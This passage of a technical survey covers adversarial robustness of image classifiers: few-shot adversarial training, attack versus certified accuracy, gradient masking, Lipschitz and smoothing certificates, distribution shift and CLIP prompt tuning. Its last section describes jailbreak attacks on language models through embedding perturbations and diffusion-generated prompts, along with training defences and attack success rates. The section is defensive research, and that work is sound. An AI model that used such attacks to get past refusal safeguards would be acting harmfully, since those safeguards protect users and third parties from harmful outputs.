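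### Adversarial training on very few examples

With very little data, adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy itself. In *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) showed this for directed attacks, their term for visible changes that target the object to be recognized, such as poor lighting, motion blur or a mask over part of the image.

Clarysse and colleagues analyze a theoretical example with one informative coordinate, equal to r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and many coordinates of pure noise. The attacker can change only the informative coordinate, by at most γ < r/2, so the true class always remains recognizable. There are fewer training examples than noise coordinates. Training on perturbed examples shifts them towards the boundary and reduces the apparent separation from r to r − 2γ. With r = 12 and γ = 4.5, the separation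 falls from 12 to 3, and the classifier gives the informative coordinate only a quarter as much weight relative to the noise. They prove that robust test error increases steadily with the perturbation budget used in training.

The robustly trained classifier nevertheless classifies every training example correctly under every allowed attack, because with so many noise coordinates it can always separate the training examples. On new examples, it is less robust than a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

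The researchers found the same behaviour in networks that distinguish photographs of waterbirds from landbirds. Adversarial training on motion blur lowered robust error with 50 training images but raised it with 20. With 20 images, the networks became slightly harder to mislead but made many more mistakes on unperturbed images, and early stopping did not prevent this. When perturbations were bounded in the maximum or Euclidean norm, however, adversarial training helped even with few images. A typical PGD attack spreads small changes over the whole image rather than concentrating them on the features that define the class.

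## Attacks, worst cases and certificates

A robust accuracy of 90% under PGD means only that one attack failed on 90% of the examples, whether in the training set or the test set. A certificate is stronger because it proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction for a given example. The implications of a result on training points for new points therefore depend on whether the result comes from an attack or a proof.

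### Three accuracies on the same examples

Take a network, a set of examples and a budget γ. Robustness then has three possible measures:

- PGD accuracy is the share of examples that the network classifies correctly after a PGD attack.
- Worst-case accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation.
- Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a certifier finds a proof.

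On any dataset, these satisfy

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ PGD accuracy.

An example with a valid certificate is robust to every allowed perturbation, including any that projected gradient descent (PGD) produces. An example that survives PGD may still not be robust, because PGD can miss a successful perturbation. A robust example may also have no certificate, because a certifier can fail to find a proof.

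*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) shows how easily a search can miss an error in a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had established that 172 of the safety properties tested were each violated by some input. Ten billion random samples per property found no violation for 8 of the 172, although a more careful sampling method found violations for all of them. The network had only six inputs, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

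The invented figures below show what a close match under PGD can conceal.

| Measure | Training examples | Test examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD accuracy | 85% | 84% | 1 point |
| Worst-case accuracy | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| Certified accuracy | 12% | 11% | 1 point |

A developer who sees only the PGD figures would rightly conclude that robustness to this attack carries over to new examples. But a better attack could lower accuracy to 30% on the training set and 28% on the test set. Without the middle row, the developer could not tell whether the worst-case accuracies match, because the PGD and certified figures alone are consistent with a worst-case gap anywhere from −72 to 74 points.

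Each measure is the average of a test function that is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, so distributional generalization applies to each one separately. A training procedure with a small τ therefore keeps all three average gaps small, including the worst-case gap, which nobody can compute. However, a small τ does not limit the differences between the three measures.

This makes certificates on training points more useful than failed attacks. Suppose τ is 0.05. If average PGD accuracy is 85% on the training set, it is at least 80% on unseen examples, but another attack may succeed far more often. If average certified accuracy is 60% on the training set, it is at least 55% on unseen examples. Worst-case accuracy on unseen examples, which accounts for every attack within the budget, is then also at least 55%.

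### Gradient masking

PGD depends on the slope of the loss at its current point, and gradient masking makes that slope uninformative. The loss may be flat around the input, or so jagged that the local slope points the wrong way. A network that adds random noise to its calculations can also give a different gradient each time. Developers may cause masking unintentionally, as happened in some of the private networks that Boenisch and colleagues tested.

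PGD can make a vulnerable classifier appear robust when the gradient is zero. For the linear classifier s = 2x₁ − x₂ at the point (0.50, 0.40), PGD needed two steps to cause an error with a maximum-norm budget of 0.25. If the classifier's output is replaced with 5 whenever s is positive and −5 whenever s is negative, all predictions stay the same, so the same perturbations still succeed. But the output is now constant on each side of the decision boundary, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its random start. It succeeds only if that start already lies across the boundary, which happens about 2% of the time.

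Masking could also distort a comparison between training and test images. Adversarial training pushes the probability of the correct label towards 1 on the training images. If the computer rounds this probability to exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero and PGD stalls. This may happen more often on training images than on test images, in which case PGD would exaggerate the robust generalization gap.

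With pixel values between 0 and 1, a maximum-norm budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, so accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common class. If PGD accuracy is higher than that, the attack is failing. Running attacks that use no gradients is another check. Gradient masking can also distort other measures of robustness. Webb and colleagues mention a gradient-based estimate that should be a lower bound on the smallest successful perturbation, but is often larger than a perturbation that already succeeds.

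### AutoAttack and cycles in PGD

With plain PGD, the evaluator chooses the step size, number of steps and loss function, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack became the standard for evaluation largely because it sets these in advance and combines different kinds of attack. Two of its four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which uses momentum and adjusts the step size during the search. One of them replaces cross-entropy with a loss that does not flatten out when the network is very confident. The third attack looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth changes random square patches without using gradients. An example counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The resulting accuracy is still an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, but poor settings are less likely to inflate it.

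AutoAttack's advantage over carefully run PGD can be small. According to Doldo and colleagues, PGD with a fixed step size usually comes within one percentage point of AutoAttack's result on ImageNet. They also found that Auto-PGD often did no better than fixed-step PGD, although its developers had attributed its strength to avoiding cycles. These comparisons used established robust networks from RobustBench. The variety of attacks matters more for a new defence, which is more likely to mask gradients in an unexpected way.

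Doldo and colleagues propose stopping the attack when a perturbation recurs, which cuts the number of steps by up to 96%. This should be especially useful on training sets, because adversarially trained networks withstand the attack on most of their training images, and the attack would otherwise run for the full number of steps on each of these. A thousand steps on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take 50 million gradient computations.

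A claim that a network withstood 1,000 PGD steps can overstate how thoroughly it was tested, because most of those steps may have cycled through the same few points. In the typical case that Doldo and colleagues describe, the closest adversarial example lies just outside the box, so the image is robust at this budget. But PGD could also cycle around a low local maximum while a successful perturbation exists elsewhere in the box. Restarting from another point is then a better use of the remaining steps.

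### Certificates from a limited slope

Exact verification is rarely practical. For networks with rectified linear units it is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method grows very quickly as networks get larger. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes an approach that needs much less computation. If a network's scores can change only slowly as the input changes, a large lead for the top class guarantees that small perturbations cannot change the prediction.

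Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the scores, with changes in both the scores and the input measured in Euclidean distance. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. No perturbation shorter than

margin / (√2 · K)

can change the prediction. The factor √2 allows for the fastest way to close the margin, which is to lower the top score and raise its rival by equal amounts. With scores of 2.0 and 1.3 and K = 1, the certified radius is 0.7/1.41, or about 0.49. With K = 10 it is only 0.05.

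Most ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but the easily computed estimates are so high that the certified radii are tiny. Certified networks therefore use layers that limit K, usually to 1, and a loss function that rewards large margins. A large margin alone is not evidence of robustness, as Brau and colleagues show by comparing two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary residual network had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A network with K limited to 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

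Such certificates guarantee a stable prediction, which may still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only correctly classified examples. The certifier may also contain errors. A common method for estimating K approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates K and makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues cite an audit that got a published certifier to output 98.42% certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than this figure allows.

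Attacks and certificates are useful together because if PGD succeeds on a certified example, the certifier must be wrong. For this reason, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues ran a PGD attack under the Euclidean norm on their certified networks in *Pay Attention to Your Loss* (2021).

### Interval bounds and random noise

Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values that each pixel can take within the budget, then calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each later value. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the example has a certificate. The ranges are often too wide because the method ignores how the values depend on each other. For example, a network could compute the score 2x₁ − x₂ as a + b, where a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − 2x₂. At the point (0.50, 0.40) with a budget of 0.15, a lies between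 0.60 and 1.20 and b between −0.75 and 0.15, so the method gives the score a lower bound of −0.15. The true minimum is 0.15, because a is lowest when x₂ is small and b is lowest when x₂ is large. The prediction is therefore robust but gets no certificate. Certified training reduces the problem by minimizing the worst loss that the ranges allow, which favours weights that keep the ranges narrow.

Randomized smoothing turns an existing classifier into a new one that predicts the class the original chooses most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the input. If the two most common classes have probabilities p and q under this noise, the prediction is stable within a Euclidean radius of (σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p) − Ψ⁻¹(q)), where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is about 0.32. The certifier has to estimate p and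 q from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and every prediction requires many runs of the network. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) lists results in which certified accuracy under smoothing falls from 61% at a radius of 0.25 to 22% at a radius of 1.

### A penalty instead of a budget

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, connect training and unseen examples directly. Their attacker may move an input any distance, but pays a penalty of λ for each unit of squared distance. Let φ be the highest loss the attacker can achieve after paying:

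φ(θ; x, y) = max over δ of [ L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖² ].

Training minimizes the average of φ over the training set, with the same two-step loop as ordinary adversarial training.

The penalty can make the attacker's problem easy to solve. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most H per unit of distance. If λ is larger than H, the penalty makes the expression in brackets curve downwards in every direction, so it has a single peak that simple gradient steps will find. PGD with a fixed budget is not guaranteed to find the highest loss, because the loss may have many local maxima inside the box.

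The certificate follows from the definition of φ. Since φ is the maximum, it is at least L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖² for every δ. Rearranging and averaging over any set of examples shows that, for every attack with a Euclidean budget of γ,

average loss under attack ≤ average of φ + λγ².

Suppose the loss along one coordinate is 0.4 + δ + δ², and λ = 3. The penalized loss is 0.4 + δ − 2δ², which has its maximum of 0.525 at δ = 0.25.

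| Budget γ | Worst loss | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.510 | 0.555 |
| 0.25 | 0.713 | 0.713 |
| 0.50 | 1.150 | 1.275 |

The certificate is exact at the distance the penalized attack reaches and looser at other distances. With λ = 0.5, the penalized loss would grow without limit, so there would be no certificate.

A bound on the loss also limits the number of errors. A misclassified example has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, so if the certificate for the average loss is 0.10, at most 0.10/0.69, or about 14%, of the examples can be misclassified under attack.

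### From the training set to the whole distribution

Sinha and colleagues prove two results about new examples, one of which extends the certificate beyond the training set. With high probability, the average loss under attack over the whole distribution is at most the average of φ on the training set plus λγ² plus an error term. For a loss with limited slope, the error term shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples.

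The other result is about what they call the achieved level of robustness, which is the average squared distance that the penalized attack moves the inputs. They prove that its value on the training set approaches its value on the whole distribution at a rate of order √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor. This holds for all parameter vectors at once, so it does not matter how training chose them. The theorem assumes that:

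- the gradients of the loss, with respect to both the input and the parameters, change at a limited rate when either changes;
- λ is larger than H;
- the inputs and parameters lie in bounded regions.

The proof needs smoothness so that similar networks lead to similar perturbations. Let J be the largest rate at which the input gradient changes with the parameters. The worst perturbed input then moves by at most J/(λ − H) per unit change in the parameters. This ratio bounds what Tian and Mao call the expansiveness of an attack. With J = 10 and H = 4, the bound is 1 at λ = 14 but 100 at λ = 4.1. A higher penalty λ makes the perturbed input less sensitive to the parameters, but it also makes the perturbations smaller, so the training protects only against weaker attackers.

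Rectified linear units violate the smoothness assumption because the slope of max(0, u) jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0, so H has no finite value. However large the penalty λ is, max(0, u) − λu² still bends upwards at u = 0. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for networks with these units is NP-hard. They recommend smooth alternatives such as the exponential linear unit, which replaces the kink with a curve.

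The theorem on the level of robustness does not rule out a robust generalization gap, because it concerns how far the attack moves the inputs, not how often it causes an error. Two sets of examples could have the same average distance but different robust accuracies. The guarantee for the loss is more relevant but far too weak for large networks. The smallest network in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study has 6 million parameters. With 50,000 training images, √(d/n) is about 11 before multiplying by the bound's constants, while guessing at random among ten classes gives an average loss of only 2.3. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too large for security-critical use and recommend calculating the certificate directly on test examples.

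Their experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. They trained a network with exponential linear units on MNIST, and the certificate, calculated without its error term, stayed above the estimated worst-case loss on the test images. The penalized problem had a single peak for 98% of the training images. When they allowed larger perturbations, this was no longer true for more than 10% of the images, and the method became a heuristic like PGD training. Schmidt and colleagues found only a small robust generalization gap on MNIST, so it is also an easy case.

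### Certified accuracy on training and test images

A proof that a network is robust on every training image does not by itself show that it is robust on new images. The patchwork classifier of Li and Li is correct within a distance γ of each training example, so an ideal certifier could certify the entire training set, but new images would remain as easy to attack as before.

A network with a low Lipschitz constant is less able to memorize in this way, because its scores cannot change abruptly at the edge of each neighbourhood. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks Are More Expressive with N-Activations*, observe that fitting the training data generally seems harder for such networks than generalizing. The reverse is true in adversarial training with large networks. Béthune and colleagues add that the training loss of Lipschitz-limited classifiers approaches the test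 loss as the training set grows, but they do not say how many examples this takes.

Researchers usually report certified accuracy only for test images, so there are few direct measurements of how it differs between training and test images. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, measured the gap between training and test accuracy on unperturbed images. For SortNet, a network with certificates in the maximum norm, this gap was 4.2 points with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and 12.9 points without it.

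These figures give an upper limit on the gap between certified training and test accuracy, because certified training accuracy cannot exceed ordinary training accuracy. With dropout, SortNet classified 53.4% of unperturbed test images correctly, so its training accuracy was about 57.5%. Its certified test accuracy was 39.7%, so the certified gap is at most 18 points. Without dropout, the limit is about 32 points. Both limits are well below the 50-point gap that Schmidt and colleagues found under PGD, but mainly because SortNet fits its training images poorly.

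Altstidl and colleagues then added up to 10 million generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set. The table shows each architecture's certified test accuracy for its largest version and longest training run, with SortNet trained without dropout.

| Network | Norm and budget | Original images only (%) | With generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | Maximum, 8/255 | 34.0 | 37.5 |
| SortNet | Maximum, 8/255 | 36.5 | 41.8 |
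| GloroNet | Euclidean, 36/255 | 65.2 | 68.1 |
| LOT | Euclidean, 36/255 | 64.4 | 69.1 |

The Euclidean results look much better partly because 36/255 is only about 0.14, less than a third of RobustBench's budget of 0.5. At 8/255 in the maximum norm, the best certified accuracy here is 41.8%, compared with about 75% under AutoAttack for the best adversarially trained networks. This gap arises partly because certifiers fail to verify some robust examples and partly because the networks differ.

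With enough generated images, the gap on unperturbed images mostly disappeared, and certified accuracy tended to improve most where that gap shrank most. LOT classified more test images correctly but had similar certified radii, whereas SortNet's radii grew while its ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. Hu and colleagues suggest that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average, so training can focus on a robust boundary instead of on difficult images. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that hard images drive overfitting in adversarial training.

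Going beyond a million generated images brought almost no further benefit, even with larger networks, whereas adversarial training continues to improve past that point. Brau and colleagues cite a more optimistic result from *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), where doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. If the 5% means percentage points, going from 50,000 to a million images should add more than 20 points, but Altstidl and colleagues gained only 3 to 5. That rate therefore does not seem to hold for generated images with these networks.

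Small differences between certified methods are also unreliable. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that gives each certified training method the same careful tuning, found that much of the claimed advantage of recent methods disappeared once older ones had a fair training schedule. It also found that certified networks make many of the same mistakes, which suggests that some images are difficult for all of these methods.

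Limits on slope could also help with the privacy guarantee. Brau and colleagues describe a way to limit how fast a network's output changes with its parameters, rather than with its input. This caps each example's gradient at a known value, so private training can set its noise level without clipping. A network could in principle combine such a limit with certificates on its inputs. However, ε would still have to be about 0.1 to guarantee that certified accuracy on new images is within 5 points of that on the training set. The network would also need high certified accuracy on the training set despite that much noise.

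## Held-out inputs from a different distribution

The matching theorem covers only new examples from the same distribution D as the training set. Photographs from another camera, or of objects missing from the training set, come from a different distribution D′, and a network can lose its robustness on them no matter how stable its training was. For example, a training procedure that always returns the same network has τ = 0, but that network can still fail on every example from D′.

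### Two parts of a drop in robustness

Let A_train be average robust accuracy on the training examples, A_new on fresh draws from D, and A_shift on draws from D′, all under the same PGD attack. Then

A_train − A_shift = (A_train − A_new) + (A_new − A_shift).

Distributional generalization limits the first bracket to τ. The second bracket compares two kinds of input that the network never trained on, so the stability of training does not limit it. The second bracket is at most the total variation distance between D and D′, but this limit is rarely useful. Suppose D′ consists of MNIST digits whose black backgrounds are now very dark grey. The event "most pixels are exactly black" has a probability near 1 under D and 0 under D′, so the distance is close to 1, even though a person might not notice the change.

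A shift is easier to handle when only the share of each group in the data changes. Kulynych and colleagues consider a group that makes up a smaller share of the training data than of the data the model is later used on. If the images within each group still come from the same source, the subgroup version of distributional generalization still applies. Suppose robust training accuracy is 90% on animals and 60% on vehicles, and 80% of the training images are animals. The average is then 84%. If only 20% of the new images are animals, the same group accuracies give an average of 66%, and at τ = 0.05 the average on new images is at least 61%. This calculation doesn't work when the images themselves change.

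### A split measured on CIFAR-10

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, measured both parts of the drop for one network. They argue that ordinary networks are easy to attack because they rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. To test this, they made a version of CIFAR-10 that mainly contains the features a robust network uses:

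1. Adversarially train a network on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, start from an unrelated image or from random noise, and adjust its pixels by gradient steps until the network's last hidden layer responds to it almost as it does to x.
3. Give the resulting image the label of x.

They then trained a new network on the converted images without any attack. Its robust accuracy on standard test images was about 48% at a Euclidean budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original images. As a control, they repeated the conversion with a non-robust network, and training on those images gave a robust accuracy below 1%. The robustness therefore came from the features the adversarially trained network selected.

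The new network's robust accuracy on three sets of images, at the same budget, allows the split.

| Images | Robust accuracy | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Converted training images | 77.33% | |
| Converted test images | 62.49% | 14.84 points |
| Standard test images | 48.27% | 14.22 points |

About half of the total 29.06-point drop appeared on new converted images, and the other half appeared with the change to standard images. A perfectly stable training method could have removed only the first half, so attributing the whole difference between the first and last rows to overfitting would overstate its effect.

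The score on standard test images is well tested. Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps, and for 1,000 steps with a different loss function. They searched over step sizes for each attack, and accuracy levelled off at 48.27% under both.

The converted training and test images may follow slightly different distributions, because the network that converted them had trained on the CIFAR-10 training images but not on the test images, and probably responds to the two differently. If so, some of the 14.84 points also reflect this shift. Using a converting network trained on separate photographs would avoid the problem. Images misclassified even without an attack also count as failures, so part of the drop on standard images may be unrelated to the attack.

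### Test images far from the training data

Even test images from the original source vary in their distance from the training set. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, asked whether the more distant images are the ones on which adversarial training fails. Raw pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two photographs are alike, so they measured distance in a network's hidden layer. For each test image, they averaged the Euclidean distances to the five training images with the most similar hidden-layer values.

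One study attacked the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a similar network on Fashion-MNIST. It used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, instead of PGD, and attacked only images that the network classified correctly. On all three datasets, the attack tended to succeed more often on images farther from the training data. The trend was similar whether distance was measured in a hidden layer of a robust network or an ordinary one, and on CIFAR-10 it persisted when the distance was averaged over 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours. A network for German traffic signs showed the same trend.

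This relation does not establish that distance causes the failures, because unusual images are often difficult for other reasons, and Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training on difficult images generalizes poorly. The comparison between datasets is even weaker evidence. The attack succeeded on 6.4% of Fashion-MNIST images, 9.7% of MNIST images and 37.9% of CIFAR-10 images, but the average distance was slightly greater for Fashion-MNIST than for MNIST. The attacker also had a larger budget on MNIST (0.3) than on Fashion-MNIST (0.1).

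The CIFAR-10 success rate is probably too low. Combined with the network's 87.0% accuracy on unperturbed images, it implies robust accuracy of about 54%, but Zhang and colleagues mention that 20-step PGD reduces the same network's accuracy to below 50%.

### Small changes in contrast and brightness

Zhang and colleagues then changed the test images themselves. With pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5, they replaced each value x by

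x′ = c·x + b,

where c is slightly below 1 and b is zero or slightly above. This lowers the contrast and can add a grey background. The digits remain easy to read, and the networks classified them as accurately as before. The attacker then perturbed the changed image, with a budget of either the original 0.3 or, to allow for the lower contrast, 0.3c.

The table shows some of the MNIST results. The fifth column, calculated from the others, shows how bright the attacker can make a black background pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

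| c | b | Accuracy without attack | Attack budget | Brightest background | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.2% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.3% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 93.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

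Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness to "blind spots", regions of valid images that the training data do not cover. The fifth column suggests a more specific explanation. In all 13 combinations they tested, attack success never falls as the brightest possible background value rises. During training, the attacker could raise a black pixel to at most 0.30. Grey background pixels start above zero, so the attacker can push them beyond the range that the network has learned to ignore. Mądry and colleagues had already found that their MNIST network thresholds pixel values and that its accuracy drops sharply once the attack budget exceeds the training budget.

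Distance in the hidden layer does not explain these results. Zhang and colleagues compared the original MNIST images with versions at c = 0.7 and b = 0, and found their distances to the training set too similar to tell the two sets apart reliably. Yet attack success at the original budget rose from 9.7% to 98.6%. A monitor that uses this distance to flag unusual inputs would therefore miss the shift.

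Networks from certified training lost robustness in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested one network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, which minimizes a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, and another trained with Sinha and colleagues' penalty method. They changed the images using c = 0.9 and b = 0.05 and kept the attacker's original budget.

| Training method | Dataset | Norm and budget | Success on original images | Success on changed images |
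|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | MNIST | Maximum, 0.1 | 2.15% | 86.35% |
| Wong and Kolter | Fashion-MNIST | Maximum, 0.1 | 6.85% | 69.95% |
| Sinha and colleagues | MNIST | Euclidean, 2 | 12.2% | 58.9% |
| Sinha and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | Euclidean, 2 | 31.4% | 69.1% |

These results do not contradict any certificate. If a change moves a certified image by a distance s, measured in the same norm, only γ − s of the certified budget γ is guaranteed to remain. With c = 0.9 and b = 0.05, a black pixel moves by 0.10 and all others by less, so s equals the entire budget of the Wong–Kolter networks. If the original image was certified, the changed image must still receive the same label, but the certificate does not cover any further perturbation.

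The same reasoning offers some protection against shifts of known size. If a developer expects changes of size up to s that don't alter the true label, an example certified at budget γ + s stays robust at budget γ after any such change. If average certified accuracy on the training set were 60% at budget γ + s, with τ = 0.05, this would guarantee at least 55% worst-case accuracy at budget γ on changed new images. Surviving PGD at budget γ + s does not provide this guarantee.

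Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial training could not scale to complex images because no practical amount of data would cover all the blind spots. Later gains from generated images suggest that it can scale further than it seemed, but they don't show how the newer networks would respond to a change of contrast or background.

### Classes missing from the tuning data

A change of source can also introduce new classes. An ordinary classifier has no output for a class it never trained on, but a user can add a class to CLIP just by supplying its name. CLIP turns the image and a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", into vectors, then picks the class whose phrase vector is most similar to the image vector.

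Prompt tuning adapts such a model with little compute by replacing the words around the class name with vectors learned from examples. The rest of the model stays unchanged. Adversarial prompt tuning learns these vectors from images that PGD has perturbed. In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested how far the resulting robustness extends to unseen classes. They split the classes of each of 11 datasets into two groups, tuned the vectors on 16 images per class from one group, and tested on both. The model had already undergone adversarial training. They used 3-step PGD for training and 100-step PGD with a random start for testing, both at a maximum-norm budget of 4/255.

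The table gives average test accuracies in percent for hand-written prompts, a standard tuning method called APT, and Chen and colleagues' own method, ADAPT.

| Prompts | Seen classes, no attack | Seen classes, PGD | Unseen classes, no attack | Unseen classes, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 44.51 | 14.62 | 42.16 | 16.14 |
| APT | 58.62 | 27.40 | 30.13 | 10.96 |
| ADAPT | 60.04 | 27.48 | 38.98 | 15.65 |

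All these figures are for images held out from tuning, so the difference between seen and unseen classes is not a robust generalization gap in the usual sense. For ADAPT, robust accuracy is 27.48% on seen classes and 15.65% on unseen ones, a difference of almost 12 points. With the hand-written prompts, which serve as a control, robust accuracy is slightly higher on the unseen classes, so the difference must come from the tuning. Compared with those prompts, both tuning methods add about 13 points on seen classes, but on unseen classes APT loses about 5 points and ADAPT half a point.

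In the most extreme case, EuroSAT's satellite images, APT reached 54.81% robust accuracy on seen classes and 5.33% on unseen ones. Hand-written prompts reached 22.36% on the unseen classes. Accuracies on unseen classes were lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, but the three kinds of prompt ranked in the same order.

Chen and colleagues also tracked the loss during training on Caltech101, a dataset of object photographs. Under attack, the test loss on seen classes stayed stable while the loss on unseen classes rose, so a validation set with only seen classes would not have revealed the rise. This differs from robust overfitting, which appears on new images of the same classes.

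They blame shortcuts, which are features that withstand the attack on the seen classes but carry no meaning for other classes. ADAPT therefore trains "decoy" prompts to classify perturbed images while moving away from the hand-written prompts, in the hope that the decoys will absorb the shortcuts. The main prompt must stay close to the hand-written one and point in a direction unrelated to the decoys.

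Keeping ADAPT's prompt close to the hand-written prompt seems to matter most. Removing that requirement lowered robust accuracy on unseen classes from 15.65% to 12.54%, while removing the decoys lowered it only to 14.75%. Chen and colleagues also prove that ADAPT's prompt classifies an image correctly if the hand-written prompt does so by a large enough margin. This result can guarantee no more accuracy than the hand-written prompt already has on the same perturbed images, which fits the finding that ADAPT mostly preserves robustness on unseen classes instead of adding to it.

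Tuning on a broader set of classes transferred slightly better. After tuning on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ADAPT's average robust accuracy on ten other datasets was 11.72%, compared with 10.85% for hand-written prompts. On four altered versions of ImageNet, including sketches, it was 7.84%, compared with 6.88%.

### Language models and the coverage of prompts

Adversarial training of language models usually aims to make a model refuse prompts that an attacker has designed to get harmful responses. Text consists of discrete units called tokens, so an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, as they could a pixel. But the model first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and an attacker can shift these vectors continuously with gradient steps.

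Continuous adversarial training uses this to find perturbations cheaply. For a prompt x with embedding perturbation δ, a harmful response y and a refusal r, the objective is

log p(y | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ),

where p is the probability that the model gives to a response. The inner loop changes δ to raise this difference, and the outer loop changes the model's parameters to lower it. The structure is the same as in PGD training on images, but Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, set the allowed radius so high that the projection has practically no effect. Only the number of steps, 20 or 40, limits the attack.

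Hu and colleagues argue that this training makes a model robust near its training prompts but not across the wider range of prompts people might write. A model may withstand an elaborate optimized attack and still comply when someone rephrases or translates the request. They distinguish two errors. The inner loop may fail to find the worst perturbation of a prompt, which is the error earlier work concentrated on, and the training prompts may represent real prompts poorly.

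To reduce the second, they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Ordinary language models write a response to a given prompt, but the diffusion model can also generate varied prompts that would plausibly precede a given response. For each harmful behaviour in an existing safety benchmark, the researchers generated 1,000 candidate prompts and kept the 16 most effective, for a total of 1,600 prompts. They then ran continuous adversarial training on these, with a penalty for changing the trained model's answers to ordinary requests. They call the method distributional adversarial training (DAT).

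A theorem supports the approach. Suppose the loss under attack always lies between −M and M, and let u be the average total variation distance between real and generated prompts for the same harmful response. The average losses on real and generated prompts then differ by at most 2Mu. With M = 5 and u = 0.1, they differ by at most 1. This bound has the same weakness as the similar one on the second bracket above, because nobody can measure u for natural language. It also applies to the diffusion model's full output, whereas training used a small selection of the most effective prompts.

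Hu and colleagues tested two fairly small open models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion, on 100 harmful behaviours from a second benchmark. They used five kinds of attack, one of which takes its prompts from a diffusion model. The table shows the percentage of behaviours for which an attack succeeded, so lower is better. MixAT is an earlier method that combines embedding perturbations with text attacks.

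| Training | Llama, diffusion prompts | Llama, most successful other attack | Llama, any attack | Qwen, any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 98 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 88 | 13 | 88 | 93 |
| MixAT | 77 | 4 | 77 | 75 |
| Diffusion prompts without perturbation | 23 | 88 | 88 | not tested |
| DAT | 32 | 8 | 36 | 18 |

Two further defences on Llama both failed on 94% of behaviours. DAT is the most robust overall, and it needs both components. Training on the diffusion prompts alone protects well against similar prompts, but another attack still succeeds on 88% of behaviours.

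DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from one of the five attacks. Ordinary continuous adversarial training did about as well against the other four. That one attack generates its prompts in the same way as DAT's training data, so apart from the new behaviours, the test is close to a fresh sample from the training source. The result is good evidence that training on prompts that cover a distribution brings robustness on that distribution, but weaker evidence of robustness to other shifts. The five attacks did not include the translated or rephrased requests that motivated the work.

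Training on more prompts helped if they were well chosen. On Llama, increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. (The main comparison gives 32% for 16 prompts, so the two experiments probably used different settings.) After training on the 16 least effective candidates instead, the success rate was 61%, higher than after training on a single effective prompt.

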